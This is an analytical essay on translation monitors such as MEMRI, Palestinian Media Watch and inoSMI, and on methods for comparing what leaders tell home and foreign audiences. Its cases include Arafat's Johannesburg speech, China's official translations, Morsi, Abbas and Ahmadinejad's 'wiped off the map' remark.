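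MEMRI describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, and also as directly supporting the American war on terror. The two descriptions are compatible, but the second is a better guide to how MEMRI chooses what to translate. One of its main projects follows jihadist groups, another documents antisemitism, and a third gives reformers in the Arab and Muslim world a platform. A speech about water prices fits none of these, even though it might reveal a lot about the leader who gave it. Critics dispute both MEMRI's choices and some of its wording.

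MEMRI's television project has to select narrowly. It monitors more than 100 channels, which would put out at least 2,400 hours of material a day if they all broadcast around the clock. The published clips run to "hundreds of hours" in total. The same profile mentions tens of thousands of hours of translated footage in a passage about helping the American government. MEMRI doesn't explain the difference there, though the larger figure may include unpublished work. Even tens of thousands of hours would amount to only a few weeks of broadcasts at that rate.

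Palestinian Media Watch, an Israeli group that Itamar Marcus founded in 1996, focuses more narrowly on what the leaders of the Palestinian Authority, Fatah and Hamas tell their own people through television, schoolbooks, sermons and other channels they control. In a profile that reached the Danish parliament's foreign affairs committee in 2011–12, the group says it looks for signs of whether the Palestinian Authority is preparing its people for peace. It is the only one of these monitors whose work centres on the difference between domestic and foreign audiences, because it assumes, not always correctly, that what leaders say at home shows what they intend.

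Robin Koerner founded the website Watching America in 2005 to show Americans how the rest of the world sees them. It does not focus on a single adversary. Its volunteers, who are native speakers of the source languages, have translated newspaper articles from 24 languages, including Armenian and Swahili. Each translation links to the original, so anyone who knows the language can easily check it. Most of the articles are opinion pieces by journalists, which makes the site more useful for following foreign opinion than for finding out what foreign governments have promised.

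### A state monitor for readers at home

The Russian site inoSMI, short for "foreign mass media", has published foreign articles in Russian since 2004. It belongs to the state media group Rossiya Segodnya. It translates for the public, whereas BBC Monitoring and FBIS were set up to inform officials. Its first editor, Yaroslav Ognev, claimed a daily audience of 70,000 to 90,000 in 2007. Some professional translators work there, but readers also suggest articles and have done a noticeable share of the translating unpaid.

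Most of what inoSMI translates is Western commentary on Russia and its neighbours. For years much of this was hostile to Russia, even though the government paid for the site. Ognev thought his readers were dissatisfied with the Russian press and admired Western journalists. Another possible explanation for the hostile articles is that a steady supply of them helps persuade Russians that the West is against them. When the state news agency RIA Novosti replaced Ognev in 2009, it announced that the site would carry balanced views as well as critical ones. Canada imposed sanctions on inoSMI in February 2023 over Russian propaganda.

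A service like this could in principle show Russian voters what their president had promised a Western newspaper, exposing him to the domestic audience costs that Fearon described. Its owner has little reason to allow that when the promise is embarrassing. Western governments may not be much keener to have their own leaders' foreign interviews translated for voters, but they don't usually own the outlets that would translate them.

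| Monitor | Began | Run by | Translates | Main readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC Monitoring | 1939 | BBC | Media from about 150 countries into English | Government, BBC newsrooms, paying subscribers |
| FBIS, now the Open Source Enterprise | 1941 | CIA | Foreign media into English | US government |
| Palestinian Media Watch | 1996 | Israeli private group | Palestinian media, sermons and schoolbooks | Israeli officials, foreign politicians |
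| MEMRI | 1998 | American charity | Middle Eastern, South Asian and Russian media, mainly into English | US officials, journalists, universities |
| inoSMI | 2004 | Russian state media group | Foreign articles into Russian | Russian public |
| Watching America | 2005 | Volunteers | Foreign articles about the US into English | General public |
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Chinese technology policy into English | US policymakers |

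### When a government relies on private monitors

In January 2012 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the government and army had unofficially handed some of their monitoring to MEMRI and Palestinian Media Watch. Ravid's article, *Israeli government uses PMW material to monitor incitement*, cited several unnamed high-ranking government and military sources. They said that Military Intelligence had moved its attention to blogs and social media after the Arab uprisings of 2011, and had almost stopped watching the main Arabic television channels in real time. Soldiers were listening to the Friday sermons on Palestinian television a few days late. A reorganisation in 2007 had already dispersed Hatzav, the unit that followed open sources, among other departments. As a result, the sources said, the government was getting most of its information on anti-Israel incitement from the two private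 groups.

The army denied this, saying that its unit followed the Arabic media in real time, "24 hours a day, every day of the week", and that any other claim was unfounded. The two accounts contradict each other on live monitoring, and an outsider can't tell which is right. Some of the officials who spoke to Ravid may have had a grievance, since members of Netanyahu's office had just complained to the head of Military Intelligence about the army's work.

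The Prime Minister's Bureau confirmed one part of the story, that it and other government offices subscribed to Palestinian Media Watch's emails. Netanyahu had cited material from the group's roundups in the weeks before the article, and his staff insisted that they carefully checked the source and its credibility before the government used anything. Ravid called the group's material mostly professional but noted the group's links to the political right.

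Palestinian Media Watch has the full text on its website, under a headline that presents the story as an endorsement, although Ravid's sources were complaining about neglect. *Officials*, a partial reprint in the American Jewish newspaper The Forward, has the same main claims and the army's denial, so the group does not seem to have altered those parts.

Ravid reports that Netanyahu had raised incitement in at least five press releases and two speeches within a month, and that a ministry compiled an "incitement index" for senior members of the cabinet. Officials can get examples of incitement from a group that collects them, but they will find it harder to learn whether such statements are becoming more common, because that requires someone to count the statements that don't incite as well. Checking the source of each quotation, as Netanyahu's staff said they did, doesn't show whether incitement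 is increasing.

### What machine translation makes cheap

A professional translator produces perhaps 2,500 words in a working day, and an hour of talk radio contains about 9,000, so translating that hour takes one person more than three days. FBIS therefore had to select material before translating it. Software can now transcribe the hour and produce a rough English version in minutes, for very little money. This lets a monitor with good software select material after it has been translated, at least roughly.

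In *Live Page Translation*, BBC News Labs, the BBC's experimental unit, describes a project to translate foreign sources into the languages the BBC's journalists work in. A journalist in the Hausa service, for example, may need to follow news in Arabic, Turkish, Somali and Swahili. Doughty reported in September 2025 that staff at BBC Monitoring were testing artificial intelligence tools to keep track of what different outlets were saying. The tools give a broad overview, but people still make the decisions, and staff have to take training in AI.

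The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI, 2025) reviewed AI translation in journalism and concluded that human review remains necessary, especially for anything meant for the public. It also found that journalists around the world don't benefit equally from these tools. Translation software generally works best in languages with large amounts of digital text to learn from. Foreign audiences may therefore take longer to find out what a leader tells voters in a smaller language, on a local station with poor sound, than what a leader posts in Russian or Spanish.

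Three kinds of work remain hard to hand over to machines even in the major languages, and one is translating ambiguous statements. Russian has no word for "the", so if the defence minister says in Russian that troops will leave border districts, he may mean some border districts or all the ones under discussion. A translator into English usually has to choose. A careful human translator can add a note that the original allows both readings, but a machine usually produces one fluent sentence with no sign of the ambiguity. Newer systems can explain it if asked, but a reader who knows only English has no reason to suspect it.

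Allusion causes a different problem. Instead of vowing to stay, the minister might quote a line from an old song about soldiers who died rather than abandon a fort. Every listener in the province would understand him, and so would a monitor who grew up with the song. But even if the software translated every word correctly, an analyst searching the English text for "withdrawal" or "border" would miss the line. Here too, a modern language model might recognise a famous song, but only if instructed to look for allusions, and it would probably miss a local one.

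The third is choosing what matters, which software already helps to do. A tool that gives a journalist an overview of 50 outlets has already filtered their content. The journalist then chooses from what is left, and is unlikely to go back to the recordings. Anyone who compares a published translation with the original can find an error in it, but if a poor machine translation makes a statement look dull, nobody will pick it out, and there will be no published translation to compare.

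## Comparing the native-language and English versions

A published translation shows what a leader told one audience. To find out whether he told another audience something different, a monitor has to find the matching statement and compare the two. Even well-known examples can fail this check. In May 1994 Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), called for a jihad over Jerusalem in a speech he gave in English at a Johannesburg mosque. *Don't be fooled by Iran in English*, a March 2026 opinion essay from Future of Jewish, nevertheless contrasts that speech with his public talk of reconciliation and sums up the pattern as "peace-seeking in English, militant and even genocidal in Arabic".

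### Six checks on the Johannesburg speech

A monitor should start from the whole recording, or at least a full transcript. A South African journalist secretly taped Arafat's closed-door speech in Johannesburg, according to the Center for Israel Education, and Israel Radio played the tape a week later. Near the start of *Arafat's Speech in Johannesburg*, Hack Liberty's copy of the broadcast text, he asks his listeners to excuse his "poor language in English", which anyone who knows only the most quoted lines will have missed.

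Arafat gave the speech while he was in South Africa for Nelson Mandela's inauguration as president, a few days after signing an agreement with Israel on Palestinian self-rule in Gaza and Jericho. His listeners in the mosque understood the same language as the foreign reporters who questioned him later, so the two audiences were separated only because he spoke behind closed doors. A tape recording exposed the speech, and no translation was needed.

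The monitor then compares passages on the same subject. In the mosque, Arafat called the agreement "the first step and not more than that". He also said he considered it no more than the pact that the Prophet Muhammad had made with the Quraysh, the leading tribe of Mecca, according to Indiana University Press' *Yasir Arafat, Speech in Johannesburg, 10 May 1994*. On Jerusalem, he said the jihad would continue. A possible public counterpart is his press conference in Oslo eight days later, where he said he was committed to the accord with Israel and opposed to violence, according to *Arafat Says He Wants Jihad for Peace While Israelis Finish Gaza Withdrawal*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. The match is imperfect because by then the tape had been broadcast and he was defending himself. A public statement from before the broadcast would better show what he was telling Israelis while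 he still thought the mosque speech was private.

If the languages differ, two people should each translate the passages from the recording without seeing the other's version, since a translator who has already read "holy war" is likely to hear it. If they agree on what the speaker promised, the original is probably clear; if not, the monitor can print both versions. Only a few words of the Johannesburg speech needed to be translated twice. *Jihad* means struggle, armed or peaceful, although English speakers generally take it to mean a holy war. Interpreting the reference to the pact Muhammad made at Hudaybiyya in 628 required someone who knew the story.

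The monitor should also ask the speaker's office for comment. The office may point out a misquotation or a missing passage, and any answer is another statement to compare. In Oslo, Arafat confirmed that he had called for a jihad and explained that he meant a peaceful crusade.

The last check is whether one person could sincerely hold both positions. A practical way to do it is to write down the most plausible single view that would lead someone to make both statements, then look for anything in either text that rules it out. Arafat reminded the mosque that Omar, later a caliph, had rejected the pact as a despicable truce, whereas Muhammad had accepted it, "and we are accepting now" the accord with Israel. He may have been telling Muslims who disliked the agreement that a humiliating deal can be worth accepting. His critics point out that the truce was meant to last ten years and that Muhammad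 took Mecca after two, so they heard a hint that the PLO would break its word once it was stronger. (Traditional Muslim histories blame allies of the Quraysh for breaking the truce first.)

Arafat's words allow both readings, so the comparison does not prove that he was lying to Israel. "First step" is also consistent with the accord, which was an interim agreement that left Jerusalem for later talks. His explanation of *jihad* is less convincing. JTA's *Remarks Attributed to Arafat Could Derail the Peace Process* quotes him as saying on the tape, "Our main battle is Jerusalem", and few people who hear "jihad" and "battle" in the same speech would think he meant negotiations.

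The Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, told reporters that the speech could derail the peace process, but his army still finished withdrawing from Gaza that week. Israel then demanded that Arafat reaffirm his commitment in writing, and one of Arafat's advisers rejected the demand as unnecessary, according to The Independent's *Israel raps Arafat over 'jihad' call* (1994). Less than three weeks after the Johannesburg speech, Arafat repeated the comparison in front of PLO officials, who "exchanged meaningful looks". The Christian Science Monitor's *Palestinian Leader Attempts To Explain His Remarks* judged from the full text that he was mainly trying, without success, to clarify what he had said in the mosque.

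### Whose words are on the page

A recording of the leader speaking is the best evidence of what an audience heard, but many of the texts that monitors compare are less direct records of the speech.

Foreigners in the room hear a leader's remarks in words the interpreter chose, usually in a hurry. Mokry (2022), a political scientist who works on Chinese foreign policy, cites a study by Gu of the Chinese premier's annual press conferences. Gu found that the interpreters frequently used the past perfect in English, and argued that this made the government look more efficient and responsive. Some of the pattern may come from grammar, because Chinese verbs have no tenses and an interpreter into English must pick one. Either way, a monitor who compared the premier's Chinese with the interpreter's English would be comparing two speakers. If the government later publishes the interpreter's version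 as the official text, the difference can be attributed to the government.

Officials can also edit a transcript before they publish it. At a 2012 Chinese foreign ministry briefing, 14 of the 18 questions concerned the expulsion of Melissa Chan, a reporter for the television network Al Jazeera. The ministry left all 14 out of its online transcript, according to an Associated Press report in The Irrawaddy, a Burmese news outlet. Comparing that transcript with a faithful translation would not have revealed the omission, because the translation would have omitted the same questions. A monitor would have needed a recording or an account from a reporter who was there.

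A readout, an official summary of a call or meeting, is even further from what was said, because officials decide what to mention and how to put it. Bell (2022) warns in *Translators and traitors* that the Chinese foreign ministry's English texts often come from edited paraphrases of what leaders and spokespeople said. A monitor may therefore find no Chinese sentence that corresponds to an English one.

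The South China Morning Post's *‘Never right’* (2025) reports that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called Beijing's English translations "never right" and urged his colleagues to go back to the Chinese originals. Bell agrees that a professional translation of the Chinese is the better basis, but he would keep the official English as a supplement. He thinks the English may sometimes be closer to what Chinese diplomats tell other governments in private, because the ministry writes its Chinese statements more for readers at home and worries less about its domestic image in the English ones.

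Two governments may also describe the same meeting in different terms. After a summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Washington announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of "Super Intelligence Dialogue", politely neither adopting nor rejecting the term.

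The two governments' accounts differ, and one side may have exaggerated how much they agreed on. But each may still have told every audience the same thing. Beijing would have been sending a double message if it had accepted "super intelligence" in its English statement but avoided any such phrase in the Chinese one.

### Counting differences in China's official translations

Individual cases can't show how often official versions differ. *What's Lost in Translation?* describes Mokry's attempt to count the differences in 91 Chinese speeches and policy documents from 2013 to 2019. She compared the official English translations with the original passages on the government's view of the world, its foreign policy goals and its means of reaching them. She sorted the differences into three types: minor ones, which leave the meaning intact; differences in degree, which make the same point more strongly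 or more weakly; and substantive ones, which change the meaning.

| Type | Mokry's translation of the Chinese | Official English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | "international situation" | "world" |
| Degree | "push forward the establishment of" a community in which all people share a future | "build" that community |
| Substantive | The United Nations is at the core of the "current" global governance system | The same sentence without "current" |

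More than half of the documents differed in some way between the Chinese and English versions, and almost half contained at least one difference of substance or degree. In 70% of the substantive differences, the Chinese text signalled more ambitions at odds with existing international norms than the English did. For example, the Chinese version of the report to the Communist Party's 19th congress says the government intends to accelerate the transformation of the global governance system. The English version says it has encouraged the system's evolution, which replaces a commitment to future action with a mild description of the past.

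The official English versions of some of Xi's own speeches omit passages that appear in the Chinese. The English version of his speech at a 2015 summit with Latin American countries leaves out a long explanation of how developing countries had gained strength and shifted the international distribution of power. The English version of his speech to the 2016 G20 summit leaves out a detailed account of problems in the international environment. The foreign leaders at those summits were presumably listening to interpreters, so they may have heard the missing passages.

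The Chinese and English versions of every party congress report differed, but those of most domestic speeches by the party leader and the foreign ministers did not. That is odd if translators mainly aim to hide what leaders tell the Chinese public. One possible explanation is that the government chooses which domestic speeches to translate and never releases the awkward ones in English.

Sorting differences into the three categories takes judgement. "Current" in the sentence about the United Nations could be a hint that China expects the arrangement to change, or it could be a redundant word that a translator cut. In the example of a difference in degree, the English "build" sounds firmer than the Chinese, although Mokry found that the Chinese texts generally use the stronger verbs. The percentages also rest on a small number of cases. When she machine-translated the Chinese texts, 94.7%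 of the substantive differences appeared in Google Translate's version and 97.4% in DeepL's, which would fit a total of 38 differences.

Still, carelessness seems a poor explanation for the substantive differences. A translator at the foreign ministry has written that staff weigh every word repeatedly. Minor differences fell from about two per document in 2013 to almost none by 2019, which is consistent with translators becoming more careful, but substantive differences rose sharply at the end of the period. Mokry leaves open why the government makes the changes.

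Her test of machine translation is encouraging for monitors who can't read Chinese. Both programs caught every difference in degree. The one substantive difference that both missed was in a 2019 policy paper, which describes China as "a country" that had suffered humiliation in the English version and as a great power in the Chinese. She tested the programs only on differences she had already found by hand, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms they would raise. Monitors could reasonably use the software to mark suspicious passages for a human translator.

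### Russia's paired transcripts

*Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (Blinova, Emuru and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger collection for Russia. It includes 13,340 Russian and 10,553 English transcripts from the Kremlin's website, covering the end of 1999 to September 2025. The Kremlin gives both versions of a speech the same identification number, so a computer can pair them without relying on titles. Of the Russian transcripts, 10,094 have an English counterpart and 3,246, almost a quarter, do not. There are 459 transcripts that appear only in English. The collection also includes 6,056 Russian and 5,057 English transcripts from the foreign ministry.

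Many of the speeches that exist only in Russian probably concern domestic business of little interest to foreigners, and the Kremlin's English site is less complete for the early years, so a missing translation does not necessarily mean that the Kremlin wanted to hide a speech. The length of the texts is more suggestive. English usually needs more words than Russian, and the foreign ministry's English texts are longer on average (1,392 words against 1,099). But the Kremlin's Russian texts are longer than its English ones (1,905 words against 1,453). Blinova and colleagues connect this with long meetings and press conferences that the English site translates only in part or not at all.

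The dataset labels every transcript by topic but doesn't code whether the paired versions diverge, so its figures don't measure how often President Putin tells foreigners something different. Researchers could now apply Mokry's categories to thousands of pairs. The dataset also includes machine translations of the Russian texts, which would help them find passages that the Kremlin's English versions leave out.

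### Two sets of feeds in Cairo

On 11 September 2012 protesters angry about an anti-Islam film climbed the wall of the American embassy in Cairo and tore down its flag. Egypt's new president, Mohamed Morsi, came from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that had Twitter accounts in both Arabic and English. Two days after the protest, the Brotherhood's English account quoted a senior leader, Khairat al-Shater, as relieved that nobody at the embassy had been hurt. The embassy publicly thanked him and asked whether the Brotherhood had checked its "own Arabic feeds", adding, "I hope you know we read those too." TheBlaze's *U.S. Cairo Embassy Gets Into Twitter Feud With Muslim Brotherhood* (2012) carries the Associated Press report of the exchange.

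The Brotherhood answered that it would be more helpful if the embassy pointed out the exact feed. The embassy had not replied when Egypt Independent, a Cairo newspaper, published its account and went through the Arabic posts itself.

Others who read those posts described them differently. According to a news report reposted in UMBC's *False Front Not Missed by U.S Embassy in Cairo*, the Brotherhood's Arabic account and website were praising the protests and calling for a million-man march that Friday. Mic's *US Embassy Breach in Cairo Sparks An Amusing Twitter War* found that most of the relevant posts on one Arabic feed just condemned the film and demanded that the authorities prosecute its director. The Brotherhood's political party did condemn the violence on its feed, but a day after Christopher Stevens, the American ambassador to Libya, died. Both descriptions may be accurate, since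 the Brotherhood had several Arabic outlets.

A person could support protests against the film and also be glad that no diplomat was hurt. But al-Shater's English message didn't mention that his movement was encouraging further protests, which mattered to an embassy expecting a crowd on Friday. The embassy would have needed an Arabic post praising the attack on the building to show a contradiction. It would also have had to consider that different people might have written the English and Arabic posts, though a movement is responsible for all its official accounts.

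George Washington University's *More on Twitter Diplomacy* relays a complaint that the embassy's reply was cheeky, undiplomatic and unlikely to calm anyone down. The reply's practical weakness was that it quoted no Arabic, so the Brotherhood could ask which sentence the embassy meant. If the embassy had published one Arabic sentence with a translation beside it, the Brotherhood would have had to explain that sentence.

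### Morsi's old remarks

A few months later, in January 2013, remarks that Morsi had made before becoming president spread. In a 2010 speech, as a Brotherhood leader in opposition, he said Egyptians should "nurse our children and our grandchildren on hatred" of Jews and Zionists. In a television interview that year, he called Zionists bloodsuckers and "the descendants of apes and pigs". The Forward's *U.S. Blasts Morsi ‘Apes and Pigs’ Remark on Jews* quotes both remarks. *White House Condemns Morsi’s Anti-Semitic Remarks* (Pontz, 2013) attributes their spread to the English translation. But an Egyptian satirist had also shown the footage on television, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *White House condemns 2010 Morsi slurs on Jews* (2013), so foreigners were not the only ones exposing him.

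Fox News' *Egypt says 2010 video of Morsi criticizing Jews, Zionists* dated the interview to September 2010, while MEMRI dated it to March. The discrepancy hardly matters here because Morsi was in opposition all that year. It would matter a good deal if he had assured an American delegation of his tolerance in, say, June.

The remarks alone don't show that Morsi said different things to different audiences, since nobody produced an English statement from 2010 to compare with them, and his job had changed since then. But their publication forced him to make a new statement in front of both audiences. The White House condemned the remarks on 15 January and called on him to make clear that he respected people of all faiths. The State Department said they complicated American efforts to give Egypt economic and military aid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US demands Morsi repudiate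 'deeply offensive' comments*.

The next day, Morsi met visiting American senators. His spokesman said afterwards that the comments came from an address about Israeli aggression in Gaza and that people had taken them out of context. VOA's *Egypt* (2013) adds that Morsi distinguished between Judaism and those who practise violence against Palestinians. A monitor can check that defence against the quotations, and it fits the interview, where he was talking about Zionists, better than the speech, where he included Jews.

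The Forward's *Morsi Says 'Pigs' Remark on Jews Misunderstood* noted that this fell short of the repudiation Washington had asked for, though the administration called it "an important first step". According to Behar, in *There He Goes Again*, Morsi made matters worse at the same meeting by suggesting to the senators that Jews control the media. Pontz relays The New York Times's view that Morsi was in a bind because the words that hurt him abroad did not hurt him in the same way at home. The phrase "out of context" suited both audiences, because Americans could take it as a retreat and Egyptians who agreed with the original remarks could conclude that he had withdrawn nothing.

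### Abbas and the Paris medal

On 24 August 2023 Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, told senior members of his Fatah party in Ramallah that it was "not true" that Hitler killed the Jews because they were Jews. He said Europeans had fought them because of their social role, such as moneylending. According to DW, the speech began to attract widespread criticism about two weeks later, after MEMRI had translated the footage and shared it online. The Forward reports that other agencies verified the translation.

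Germany, the European Union and the United States condemned Abbas. The mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, revoked the city's highest honour, which she had given him in 2015 for his efforts towards peace and a two-state solution, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. *The EU's response to the latest antisemitic comments by Mahmoud Abbas* (Weimers, 2023), a written question from the European Parliament to the European Commission, quotes the speech in translation.

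Abbas did not apologise. His spokesman, Nabil Abu Rudeineh, denounced a "frenzied campaign just for quoting academic and historical writings", according to The Algemeiner's *Abbas Spokesman Doubles Down on Palestinian Leader’s Antisemitic Speech Despite Global Condemnation*. This settled whether Abbas had been quoted accurately, because Abu Rudeineh defended the words instead of disputing them.

Abbas's critics, like Morsi's, attacked what he said about Jews, and they did not need to show that he had told foreigners something different. The translation mattered because it brought the speech to people outside the room who didn't speak Arabic.

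### Iranian leaders and their two audiences

An essay in Future of Jewish makes the general charge that Iranian officials talk about law and diplomacy in English and about resistance and martyrdom in Persian and Arabic. The essay does not compare a dated Persian statement with an English one on the same subject. Its English examples come mostly from diplomats, and its examples in other languages come from clerics, commanders and broadcasters. Comparing the foreign ministry with the army would show a similar contrast in many countries.

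A fair comparison would use statements by the same official on the same subject, made on the same day if possible. For example, Iran's President Masoud Pezeshkian wrote in English on social media that he had told his foreign minister to pursue "fair and equitable negotiations" with the United States if the conditions were suitable, "free from threats and unreasonable expectations". DW reports that he attributed the decision to requests from friendly governments in the region. An analyst would compare the conditions and the reason in this post with those he gave Iranians in Persian. A president might tell foreigners that he is willing to talk but tell voters that he is only doing neighbours a favour, although Pezeshkian's English post already gives that reason.

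In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, listeners understood some of Pezeshkian's remarks as a decision to suspend attacks on the Gulf countries, but the strikes continued. State television then reported him as saying that the enemy had "misinterpreted" him. He said the neighbours were brothers but Iran was forced to retaliate when attacked, according to Business Recorder's *Iran’s president says his remarks were ‘misinterpreted by enemy’* (2026). A monitor would need the Persian recording of the first remarks to see whether they contained a condition that the reports had dropped. The continuing strikes don't prove that he was deceiving the Gulf states, because Iran's armed forces answer to the supreme leader, not the president. He may have promised something he could not deliver, like the Japanese prime minister in Putnam's account.

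An Iranian president's remarks to foreigners can also draw criticism at home. In July 2025, 24 members of parliament from Tehran published a letter attacking Pezeshkian for remarks in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. They accused him of "signaling weakness", according to the headline of Iran International's *Tehran MPs slam president for 'signaling weakness' in Carlson interview* (2025).

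A year later, one of the Iranian government's own councils accused the state broadcaster of cutting Pezeshkian's remarks and of not showing the foreign minister's interviews with foreign media during the fighting, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian government accuses state broadcaster of censoring Pezeshkian*. If that is right, the managers of state television were keeping Iranians from hearing some of what foreign audiences heard, against the government's wishes. A monitor who noticed the difference might have wrongly blamed the minister.

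### What the speakers did after exposure

None of these speakers is known to have retracted their words when they became public, and outright denials were rare. Once a recording was available, Arafat, Morsi and Abbas's spokesman argued about meaning or context rather than claiming the quotation was false. The Brotherhood could respond differently because the embassy had not given it a quotation to explain.

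The punishments came mainly from abroad, and most were symbolic. Paris gave up nothing by withdrawing a medal. The State Department's comment about aid was potentially more serious, but the department also asked for a statement, and Morsi's incomplete explanation partly satisfied the White House. Governments that need a leader's cooperation have a reason to accept a weak explanation. Israel, which had the most direct interest in Arafat's promise, asked for a letter and continued its withdrawal.

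The harshest reactions followed remarks that would have caused outrage in any language. When leaders were accused of inconsistency, as in Johannesburg and Cairo, one side or the other demanded clarification. None of these leaders clearly lost support among his own people for telling foreigners something different. The closest case is that of the Iranian lawmakers, but they objected to what Pezeshkian told Carlson, not to any mismatch with what he said at home.

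A few famous cases are a poor guide to how often exposure works, because people remember them for the uproar a translation caused. Most of the thousands of clips that MEMRI has published presumably drew no response from any government.

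## Disputes over inaccurate translation

Abbas's spokesman defended the words of the Ramallah speech and, in doing so, confirmed that the translation was right. Other speakers, or people sympathetic to them, have blamed the translator, sometimes with good reason. A monitor then has to find out what the speaker said and whether the disputed English changes the political meaning, since a translation can convey the main point despite a wrong phrase, but even a small error can reverse who is threatening whom.

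### Idiom and grammar: "wiped off the map"

On 26 October 2005 Iran's new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, spoke to thousands of students at "The World without Zionism", a conference in Tehran. He quoted Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, as saying *in rezhim-e eshghalgar-e Qods bayad az safhe-ye ruzegar mahv shaved*, and called this a very wise statement. The New York Sun's *Iranian Wants Israel ‘Wiped Off the Map’* is typical of the first reports in English. Teitelbaum (2008), in *What Iranian Leaders Really Say about Doing Away with Israel*, prints the Persian with a more literal translation, in which the regime "must be erased from the page of time".

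Juan Cole, a historian of the Middle East at the University of Michigan, was the main critic of the popular version. In *Bill Scher Importance Of Cole V*, a post on his blog, Cole (2006) asked readers to write to the editor of any newspaper that printed that version. The two versions differ in all three parts of the sentence.

| Persian | Word for word | Popular version | Cole's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
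| *in rezhim-e eshghalgar-e Qods* | this regime occupying Jerusalem | Israel | this occupation regime over Jerusalem |
| *bayad mahv shaved* | must become erased | must be wiped | must vanish |
| *az safhe-ye ruzegar* | from the page of time | off the map | from the page of time |

Cole is right that Ahmadinejad's sentence doesn't mention a map. But the English idiom "wiped off the map" means completely destroyed, and a regime that has gone from the page of time has also stopped existing. Jonathan Steele, a Guardian columnist who used Cole's wording, thought "page of time" suggested that Ahmadinejad did not expect this to happen soon. The phrase doesn't indicate timing, and later in the same speech Ahmadinejad said that "this stain of disgrace" would soon (*be-zudi*) be cleaned from the Islamic world.

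In *Steele on Ahmadinejad* (2006), another post on his blog Informed Comment, Cole argues that *mahv shodan* is intransitive because *shodan* means "to become", so he prefers to translate it as "vanish". A Persian speaker would use *mahv kardan* to say that somebody wipes something out. The New York Times had consulted Persian speakers who said that *mahv shodan* was transitive, and Cole was scathing about their grammar.

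He was right about the grammar, but that does not rule out "be erased" as a translation. Persian commonly makes a verb formed with *kardan* passive by replacing *kardan* with *shodan*, and "be erased" doesn't name who does the erasing either. Cole himself wrote "must be erased from the page of time" in a post that a reader copied into the comments on *Ahmadinejad's calls for eliminating Israel* (2006), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The other verb, *bayad*, means "must", so Ahmadinejad was endorsing the erasure as well as predicting it, whoever was supposed to carry it out.

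The political meaning depends mostly on what "this regime occupying Jerusalem" refers to. Steele took the sentence as a call to end the occupation of Jerusalem. Cole compared it with Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon ending the occupation of Gaza. The journalist Christopher Hitchens replied in Slate that, according to the same speech, the "world oppressor" had been trying to legitimise the occupying regime for more than fifty years. In 2005 Israel had held East Jerusalem, the West Bank and Gaza for only 38 years, but the state itself was 57 years old, so the phrase must mean Israel. Iranian leaders often use such expressions to avoid naming the country. The president's website added "Israel" to its report to explain the "stain of disgrace".

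Hitchens also found that Cole had misquoted the speech to an email list in April 2006, giving the quotation as *ehtelal bayad az bayn berad*, "the Occupation regime must end". Cole later attributed almost the same phrase to Khomeini, as a remark about the government of the Shah, the monarch Khomeini overthrew, so he may have mixed up two quotations. Hitchens then weakened his own case by citing a book of Khomeini's statements that uses the much stronger term *ghal-o-gham*, roughly "annihilate". Although the book shows what Khomeini thought, it can't establish which words Ahmadinejad used.

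### What Iran's own translators wrote

The "map" version came from Iran. The Mossadegh Project's *WIPED OFF THE MAP*, an essay that rejects the phrase, traces it to English news releases from the Islamic Republic News Agency, the official Iranian agency. A second Iranian agency, ISNA, used "wiped off the face of the earth". According to The Forward's *Don’t Worry, Ahmadinejad Only Wants Israel ‘Wiped From the Pages of Time’*, Ethan Bronner examined the dispute for The New York Times in 2006 and found that all the official translations, including a description on Ahmadinejad's website, referred to "wiping Israel away". Bronner concluded that the president did seem to have called for Israel's removal, but left open whether that was a call for war.

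MEMRI's translation, "eliminated from the pages of history", was milder than the Iranian agencies' wording, although critics often accuse MEMRI of making Middle Eastern speakers sound worse than they are. The same wording appears in the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs' *Ahmadinejad, Iran, and Holocaust Manipulation*. Cole told his readers that MEMRI's translation was close to his own.

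The official translations show that Iran's enemies did not invent the phrase. They are weaker evidence of what the Persian means, since a hurried news agency translator might well use a familiar English idiom. But Iranian organisations went on using similar English for years. Teitelbaum reproduces banners from Iranian rallies with the words "Israel should be wiped out of the face of the world". Michael Axworthy, a former head of the Iran section at the British Foreign Office, called some of the dispute "rather bogus" in a remark published by the Hoover Institution. He said that representatives of the Iranian regime had translated Khomeini's formula as "wiped off the map" before.

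The official English is sometimes the milder version. Posters in Teitelbaum's collection have "Down with USA" in English and "Death to America" in Arabic. An analyst who had seen only the posters would think that Iran softens its slogans for foreigners, while one who had seen only the news agencies' version of the 2005 speech would think the opposite.

### How much the "map" changes

Ahmadinejad's remark about Israel could mean three different things: that its government should fall, that the state should cease to exist, or that its people should die. The Mossadegh Project argues for something close to the first. Its author, Arash Norouzi, points out that Ahmadinejad compared Israel with three governments that had fallen, those of the Shah, the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's nuclear program*, Norouzi took this to mean regime change rather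 than nuclear genocide.

The comparisons are less mild than that suggests. A revolution removed the Shah and an invasion removed Saddam. The Soviet Union collapsed with relatively little violence, but it no longer exists as a state. Ahmadinejad used the Soviet example again in December 2006, when he told visitors that the Soviet Union "was wiped out and today does not exist" and that Israel would soon go the same way, according to the World Jewish Congress (2006).

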